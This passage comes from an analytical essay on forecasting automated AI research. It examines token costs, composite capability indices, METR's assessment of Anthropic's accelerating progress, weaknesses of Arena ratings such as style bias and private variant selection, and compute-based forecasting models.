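Falling prices make it cheaper to reach a horizon that some model has already reached, but not necessarily the longest horizon available. METR's July review quotes the conclusion of *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, that any fixed level of ability becomes dramatically cheaper over time while the best performance keeps getting more expensive.

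McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared generations of models. Newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve on four of six benchmarks, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Cheaper tokens therefore lower the cost of using current abilities, but they don't give older models the abilities of newer ones.

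This puts a delay in the forecast between when AI can do something and when using it is cheaper than hiring people. Suppose, as another invented example, that the first model with a work-year horizon costs ten times as much as a person. If the price of the same performance falls tenfold a year, the delay is one year. If it falls threefold a year, the delay is 25 months. A constant delay makes every date later by the same amount. If each new horizon arrives at a higher multiple of human cost, as Ord suspects, the delay will be longer for longer horizons.

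Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most of METR's speedrun runs. Even free tokens would have cut total spending in those runs by at most 30%.

### How many AI researchers a company could run

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its budget and the cost of each. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on agents. Ord estimated that GPT-5 costs $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which are near the limit of what it can do. The budget would pay for attempts at about 3,800 work-years of the shorter tasks, or about 420 work-years of the longer ones, a ninth as many. If half the attempts fail, the completed work is half as much.

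Many copies of an agent may also add less than the same number of people. According to METR, a company whose agent outperforms a person on the first $1,000 of spending could not simply double the gain by running it again. Agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and another run would mostly find the same ones, so returns fall as total spending on agents rises.

OpenAI already spends heavily on agents for its researchers. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay two junior researchers for an eight-hour day. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher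 every day, up from 0.5, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

A forecaster who dates the Automated Coder from METR's best-score trend has to show that the company could run enough copies at that horizon within the milestone's limit of 5% of computing power, or allow time for the cost to fall. This adjustment is small if AISI's figures for hacking tasks are typical of coding, but it could add a year or more if Ord's figures for models near their limits are typical.

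## Extrapolating composite capability indices

METR's time horizons come from one suite of tasks, and by the spring of 2026 it had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure the best models. A composite index draws on many benchmarks, so the harder ones can still distinguish between models that get full marks on the easier ones. The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. Its trend line is long and very steady, but nobody knows what score would mean that AI research is automated.

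### How Epoch AI builds the index

Epoch AI builds its capability index with item response theory, a method educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exams together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Averaging benchmark scores would not work, because companies test their models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

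The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic curve like the one METR fits to task lengths:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals D should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes D. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI.

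Epoch AI estimates all these numbers at once from the published scores. It explains in its launch post that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although these definitions depend on each other, enough models have taken the same tests for the calculation to settle on one consistent set of values. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so nothing in the method forces the index to rise steadily over time. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about ability.

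The formula depends only on α × (C − D), so Epoch AI could add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, without changing any predicted score. It therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them at 1,000 and 2,000, the index would be rising by 700 points a year instead of 14, with the same models.

### Why the line is nearly straight

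In Epoch AI's data on the best public models, the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150.0 eleven months later, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months after that, a rise of just under 15 points a year over each interval.

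Time horizons grow exponentially over the same period, but the index does not, because it is in effect a logarithmic scale. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (the share of the marks it gets divided by the share it misses) by e^α, where α depends on the benchmark. Gaining 14 points multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML. The index rises in a straight line if the odds keep multiplying at a steady rate, but this is not guaranteed, and the slope changed in 2024.

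The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay also notes that the benchmarks available at any time depend heavily on what models can do at that time. The 2024 speed-up appears in both the ECI and time horizons, but it could come from a flaw the two measures share. A forecaster who treats them as independent evidence may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

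### No score means "automated"

Index scores don't correspond to specific real-world abilities, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* they have no maximum. A forecaster can argue about whether an AI that does a month's work unaided could replace a programmer, but has no comparable way to argue that the threshold should be a score of 170 rather than 190.

If the threshold for automated AI research were full marks on every benchmark, the forecast would give the date when models exhaust the benchmarks, and Epoch AI would then add harder ones. Human researchers' scores on the same tests would give a more natural threshold. However, some tests that people find trivial are hard for AI, so a difficulty scale based on models' results would rank people strangely. It would also measure people on exam questions, which are a small part of a researcher's job.

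### Converting points into hours

Forecasters usually avoid this problem by converting index points into time horizons and using a threshold defined for those horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. Naam reports the same figure for the horizon at 80% success. He also describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a horizon at 50% success, it agrees well with METR's later figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra.

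There is a reason to expect a constant number of points per doubling. In METR's curve, an agent's odds of completing a task are (H ÷ task length)^s, where H is its 50% horizon, so doubling H multiplies the odds by 2^s. In Epoch AI's curve, one point multiplies the odds by e^α. Setting the two equal gives:

points per doubling = s × ln 2 ÷ α

With s set to 1, five points per doubling gives an α of 0.14, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. On this reading, METR's suite behaves like another ordinary benchmark in the index.

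The rule holds only if s is the same for every model and difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which breaks the second condition, since a model needs few extra points to go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

The forecast for a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) starts on 1 April 2026 from 4 hours at 80% success, which Naam reads from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from 4 hours to 167 takes 5.4 doublings, or 27 points at five points per doubling. The table uses Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year and a rate of 29 points a year, which *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives as the recent trend on Anthropic's index.

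| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings | Points | Date at 14 points a year | Date at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 27 | March 2028 | March 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | 45 | June 2029 | October 2027 |

The slower column contains less new information than it seems to. If the index rises 14 points a year and five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's direct measurement, as expected, because the conversion rate comes from METR's horizons. The index is more useful for assessing models that METR has not tested, or that its tasks can no longer measure, than for checking the forecast date.

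The five-point rule may also be out of date, because combining Epoch AI's scores with METR's 50% horizons on its revised 2026 tasks gives a lower figure.

| Models compared | Points gained | Doublings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.75 | 2.8 |

Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 index points. The figure is this low partly because METR's revised tasks reduced GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's, which fits more doublings into the same number of points. At that rate, with the index rising 14 points a year, the forecast date for a work-month horizon is September 2027 instead of March 2028.

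The last row is the least reliable. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points per doubling. Models with the same score can also have different horizons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is 50% longer than its horizon for GPT-5.

### Anthropic's own scale

The rate of 29 points a year is measured on the AECI, the version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Todd says it probably uses a larger set of benchmarks, including internal ones. Different benchmarks can stretch or compress the scale, so a point on the AECI may not equal a point on the ECI. No published conversion turns AECI points into hours, and the table's second column assumes that the two scales match.

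AECI and ECI points may not be equivalent. At five points per doubling, 29 points a year means that the time horizon doubles about every two months, while the fastest trend METR has fitted to its own measurements is a doubling every 89 days. Either Anthropic's unreleased models are improving faster than anything on METR's public chart, or an AECI point represents less progress than an ECI point.

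Carrying over the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one is safer, because the stretch cancels out if the AECI is a uniformly stretched ECI. METR estimated this ratio at 1.9. Multiplying Epoch AI's 14 points a year by 1.9 gives 26.6 points a year, which puts the work-month horizon in April 2027, a month later than in the table. This still assumes that Anthropic's acceleration will carry over to the horizon, which depends on what caused the acceleration.

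### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to stricter precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point, and it invited METR to check. Rodriguez says in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR spent 11 weeks on the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October.

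METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. According to an extract reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

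METR reported on 5 November that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's acceleration estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left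 out. Rodriguez says that almost every version showed progress at around twice the earlier speed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which was very uncertain, was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. The speed-up adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

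The public evidence for AI's role in the acceleration is indirect. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with research and seldom did it alone. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making each person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, someone who codes 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

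METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

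Outsiders can therefore examine the slope of the AECI but not most of the reasons for attributing it to AI. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold finding more seriously, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment. METR's independence and willingness to publish wide ranges are reasons to trust it, but it acknowledges that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

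### A jump or a steeper line

Toby Ord, whose estimates of agents' costs appear above, accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's previous models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off improvement. If the trend line includes a jump at Mythos, the slope after it is only about 1.4 times the earlier one. dprkay got a similar result by redrawing METR's graph. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

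A jump affects a forecast much less than a change of slope does, because it raises the line only once. The starting reading of 4 hours comes from a Mythos model, so it already includes any jump. The table applies each ratio to Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

| Reading of Anthropic's scores | Ratio of slopes | Points a year | Work-month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting acceleration | 1 | 14 | March 2028 |
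| Jump, then a steeper line (Ord) | 1.4 | 19.6 | August 2027 |
| Jump, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 | 22.8 | June 2027 |
| Steeper line (METR's estimate) | 1.9 | 26.6 | April 2027 |
| Upper end of METR's interval | 2.8 | 39.2 | December 2026 |

The December 2026 date is probably too early for public models, since in September the best of them had a horizon of about a work week even at 50% success. Ord and METR disagree about whether AI research has sped up by 40% or 90%, but their dates are only four months apart. The dates would be further apart for more distant thresholds.

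### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's models may have improved quickly because they had fallen behind. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test. In March 2024 Anthropic had the best model, Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. By the end of September 2025 its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.9, about 3 points behind GPT-5 at 150.0. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, slightly above the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7.

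On the public index, Anthropic's models improved by 12.9 points a year in the earlier period and 22.4 in the later one, 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic had stayed 3 points behind, the later rate would have been about 17 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate. Catching up would explain somewhat more than half of the acceleration in Epoch AI's data. The calculation is crude because it uses only the end points, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the newest models extend about 3 points either way.

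METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. It also suggested that Anthropic's models might have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

The timing of Anthropic's newest models is the best evidence that it was not only catching up with its rivals. A company that is only catching up should slow to its rivals' pace once it draws level. Anthropic had drawn level on the public index by June, but adding the models it finished between July and October raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Rivals may have had better unreleased models, in which case Anthropic was still behind.

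### Spending and easily checked tasks

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running agents. The economists could count spending on agents as a rising input, while METR could count it as use of AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

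The cause of the faster progress affects the curve a forecaster should draw after the last measurement. If the cause is spending, the line will stay steep only while spending keeps accelerating, and may then return to roughly its old slope. If AI causes most of it, each better model could make the next one arrive sooner, in which case even a straight line at 1.9 times the old slope would give dates that are too late. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

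METR also recognised that the AECI measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement on other work. On OpenAI's real research tasks, for example, horizons seem to have grown quickly at 50% success but hardly at all at 80%. The index could also understate improvement. Rodriguez notes that METR found little acceleration in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks during a period when AI was helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

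### Anthropic's acceleration and the steady public frontier

The top score on Epoch AI's index shows no comparable bend. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, although the second period falls mostly after October 2025. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the index's existing trend.

One company can speed up without changing this line's slope, because the line tracks the best public model from any company. If OpenAI led before and Anthropic leads now, Anthropic's slope must have been steeper than the frontier's in between. The frontier also omits unreleased models. Zvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the internal models rule this out.

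METR has its own index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling in an appendix to their November update. The update covers public models, so outsiders should be able to check MCI more easily than the AECI, but the update cannot settle a dispute that depends on unreleased models.

Which slope to use depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher would first exist inside one company, probably before the public could use it, so the fastest company's internal progress is the more relevant measure if that pace lasts. Epoch AI's slope is better measured, and anyone can check it, but using it for these milestones assumes that no company is progressing faster internally. Raising the slope from 14 points a year to 1.9 times that rate makes the work-month date 11 months earlier.

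## What Arena ratings can and cannot say about research automation

Most benchmarks in a composite index have answers that somebody can check. Arena's visitors judge the replies themselves, so its ratings also cover open-ended requests, which make up much of research and which benchmarks mostly leave out. Arena reported more than 82 million votes in 2026, so the ratings rest on a lot of data. But Arena rates only AI models, so a forecaster has even less basis for choosing a threshold than with an index.

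### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the names. The designers asked for comparisons because they could not get so many people to apply the same marking scheme.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant one score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

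chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. As in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning a vote. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes, and one 500 points ahead should win 95%.

Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. Ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 900 fit these results and imply that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters never compared the two. Ratings of 5,100, 5,000 and 4,900 fit equally well, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Chiang and colleagues get a single solution by fixing one model's score at zero, though any other number would work equally well.

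### No researcher on the scale

Arena votes can supply two of the three numbers the date formula needs, the current rating and the yearly gain, but not the threshold. If a model leads its rival by 500 points, people nearly always prefer its answers, but both models could still be useless in a laboratory, or both could be excellent.

A forecaster could set a threshold by entering human researchers as anonymous contestants, which would rate them on the same scale as the models, and then estimating when models would pass them. But Arena visitors judge short exchanges, while a researcher's work can take months. The contest would have to be redesigned so that experts voted on something like finished analyses or research proposals.

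The other way is a rule that ties rating points to tasks, like the rule of five index points per doubling of the time horizon. The data don't seem to support one. By METR's measurements, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 1.7 doublings longer than Claude Opus 4.6's. But *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家 for 5 to 11 October, lists Opus 4.6 at 1504 on the general text board and Astra outside the top ten, which means Astra's rating is 1494 or lower. On coding requests alone, Opus 4.6 has 1550 and Astra 1542, a difference within the margin of error. A conversion based on these two models would predict a longer horizon for a lower rating.

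None of the forecasts described so far dates automated research from Arena ratings, and the missing threshold is reason enough not to.

### How fast the ratings are rising

Iranian news agency Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) gives the ratings for 21 August 2026. The October table and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which covers 23 to 29 November, extend the series to 100 days. The table below tracks the highest rating on each of three boards. On the web development board, people vote on web pages that models build.

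| Board | 21 August | 11 October | 29 November | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all requests | 1508 | 1525 | 1527 | 69 |
| Text, coding requests only | 1552 | 1562 | – | 72 |
| Web development | 1691 | 1813 | 1822 | 478 |

November's best web development model should beat August's best 68% of the time. On the text board, the figure is only 53%.

These rates are very uncertain. The 10-point rise on coding requests is smaller than the October leader's margin of error of ±17 points. Nearly all the gain on the text and web boards came before mid-October, and from then until the end of November the web board rose at a rate of only 67 points a year. New models' first ratings can also be too high. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the web board at 1838 in the mid-November edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), but two weeks later, with nearly twice as many votes, it had 1822. A forecaster who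 stopped at the earlier table would have calculated a rate of 624 points a year.

Since the zero point is arbitrary, a rising top rating could also mean that the whole scale has moved. Older models' ratings changed little between August and November, so the scale stayed roughly in place and the gains come from new models. On the web board, Qwen 3.8 Max went from 1669 to 1671 and Kimi K3 Max from 1674 to 1658. On the text board, Opus 4.6 went from 1504 to 1503.

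If a forecaster set a threshold 500 points above the November leader, a model at that threshold would win 95% of votes against that leader. At the 100-day rates, the top model on the web board would reach the threshold in December 2027, and the top model on the text board would reach it in February 2034. The same companies, and often the same models, compete on both boards, so the six-year gap comes from what people ask for and how easily they can see a difference. Neither date has any known connection to research.

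### What voters reward

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists to its calculation, as if each were a contestant with its own rating. If people tend to prefer the longer of two answers, the length term absorbs that preference and the model's rating reflects the rest. The correction can't be exact, because some answers are longer because they are better. It also doesn't suit every kind of request. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes on web searches differently, and in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected ratings for that board.

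Companies can train a model to suit the voters. In April 2025 Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the board was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a company could gain by training on Arena data. They raised the share of that data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of people, so the result can't show how far a rating would rise. That is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on Arena's kind of request without improving much in general. A trend that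 includes such gains would overstate progress towards automating research.

Voters' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 between models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This share also rose among repeat voters, so the arrival of more critical visitors doesn't explain the whole increase. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

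This supports using the ratings to compare models, but forecasters can't date when answers become good enough by looking for the point when people stop voting "both are bad". That is the only voting option for judging whether answers are good enough, and its share of all votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over those 15 months. In the same period, the models improved so much that an average one from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the start.

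### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was about private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings, and publish only the one they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and the group thought Arena had shown Cohere's models too rarely.

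A rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the best of many ratings is on average too high. To show this, the researchers entered the same small model twice under different names. One copy got 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, which Cohere's internal tests had rated about equally, got 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, choosing the best of several variants added more, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

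Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed variants would differ. It estimated that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fell to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the identical copies' ratings did not really disagree, because their margins of error overlapped.

Arena's figure is about right if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical models should be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, the highest-rated of 27 would be about 22 points too high. Larger gains require variants that voters like to different degrees. Arena regards finding a variant that voters prefer as a real improvement, but a company could do that by giving the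 model a friendlier tone.

Even an 11-point bias matters on the text board, where the top rating rose by only 19 points in 100 days, though it would matter little on the web board, where the top rating rose by 131. The bias is also largest for the newest models, so it makes recent progress look faster.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants tested privately, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither. According to the late October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants before release, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. But since September 2025, a model that Arena tested privately has carried a "preliminary" label until it has enough votes cast after its release. That month Arena also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked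 arbitrary.

New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In March 2026 Arena started turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. People favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena added corrections for both biases when it began counting these votes in May. Anyone extending a trend across such a change has to check that older models' ratings didn't jump.

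In June Arena added a board for agents that relies less on preferences. It tracks signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to correct the agent. This resembles delegated work more closely, but the data cover only a few months, and Arena redefined two of the signals in September and October.

### Contest ratings that include people

Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests, also calculates ratings from who beats whom, but its contestants are mostly people. Its numbers are as arbitrary as chess ratings, though readers can look up which programmers have a given rating. A model that earns the same rating as a known programmer should do about as well in the next contest. A forecaster can therefore choose a meaningful threshold, such as the rating of the best human contestant, and estimate when models will pass it.

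The resulting date would be for winning programming contests. A contest problem takes at most a few hours, is precisely stated, and has a solution that a program can check, which makes it even tidier than METR's tasks in these respects. It also doesn't require deciding which problem is worth solving or how to use scarce computing power.

### Ordering models and detecting changes of pace

Arena ratings are best suited to ordering models by how much people like their answers. Even for this, small gaps mean little, and in late November the models ranked third to tenth on the text board were within 11 points of one another. Arena now also gives the best and worst rank each model could hold, given the margins of error. The ranking is a poor guide to research ability. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six models METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, but it was 30th on the text board, 21 points behind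 the older Opus 4.6.

Ratings can also show a change in the pace of progress if the earlier and later growth rates come from the same board, are calculated in the same way, and are based on requests hard enough for better models to give visibly better answers. The text board may no longer meet the last condition. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 was only 4 points above Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier, so people would prefer Opus 5.5 about 51% of the time. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving over those months at nearly twice their earlier rate on the company's own index. On the web board, Opus 5.5 was 129 points above Opus 5's August rating, but that board has existed in its current form only since November 2025 and has no earlier rate for comparison.

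Arena's board for expert-level requests may be more useful. Only 5.5% of requests qualify, and Arena reports that they separate models more sharply than the rest. But each model gets fewer votes on this board, so the margins of error are wider and it is harder to tell a real change of pace from chance.

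## Forecasting from effective compute

Time horizons, index scores and Arena ratings measure what finished models can do. Some forecasters instead project the growth of effective compute, the hardware and algorithmic efficiency that go into the models, and estimate how much of it automated research would require. Companies plan their chip purchases years ahead, so a forecaster can account for a slowdown before it appears in test scores. But nobody has observed how much compute automated research needs, so each forecaster has had to infer it from other evidence.

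### Brains, gaps and orders of magnitude

In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A brain might perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the first billion seconds of a person's life come to about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor, the total for every nervous system in evolutionary history, was about 10⁴¹. She spread her probability over these and several anchors in between, then estimated when falling chip prices, rising budgets and improving algorithms would make enough compute available. Her median date was about 2050.

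Cotra's anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, and she also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated that it had halved every 8.4 months for language models between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same figure. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, while halving every 8.4 months cuts it by a factor of about 20,000. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for the event she was forecasting.

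Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the same foundation added a second threshold. He guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, an AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10³⁶ operations and one able to do 20% of it would need about 10³². AI that had automated the first tasks would speed up work on chips and algorithms, so companies would reach the higher threshold sooner. He gave roughly even odds that going from 20% to 100% automation would take less than three years.

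In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set his threshold for automated AI research by analogy with earlier models. He estimated that computing power was adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, and better algorithms about another half. His best guess for total growth from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027 was five orders of magnitude, within a range of three to six. That was roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size could plausibly produce models that do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for methods such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has.

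School ages are a weak anchor, because a child's progress through school has no known relation to orders of magnitude of compute. The growth rates Aschenbrenner used are close to those of more recent models, so his early date comes mostly from his threshold.

### Kwa's model, step by step

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa assumes that hardware grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026. At those rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

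A logistic curve then converts effective compute into the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

automated share = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ E)^v)

E is effective compute, and E_half is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly the share of tasks AI can do rises with E. Kwa estimates that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. His colleague David Rein would raise the lower end of the 1/v range to 2.1.

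Automation then feeds back into software progress:

software growth rate ∝ (human researchers ÷ (1 − automated share))^α × compute^ζ ÷ efficiency^β

The first bracket is people's effective labour, which rises as AI takes over more tasks. The exponent α determines how much extra labour helps, ζ determines how much extra compute helps, and β determines how much harder each improvement is than the last.

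### The same forecast with constant growth

Without the feedback, and with effective compute growing 13-fold every year, the date follows from one line of arithmetic. The logistic curve multiplies the odds that AI can do a task (the automated share divided by the rest) by 13^v each year, so:

years needed = (1/v) × ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln 13

An automated share of one third, within Kwa's range for January 2026, means odds of 1 to 2. A share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, 198 times higher.

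| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Years | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | 3.1 | Early 2029 |
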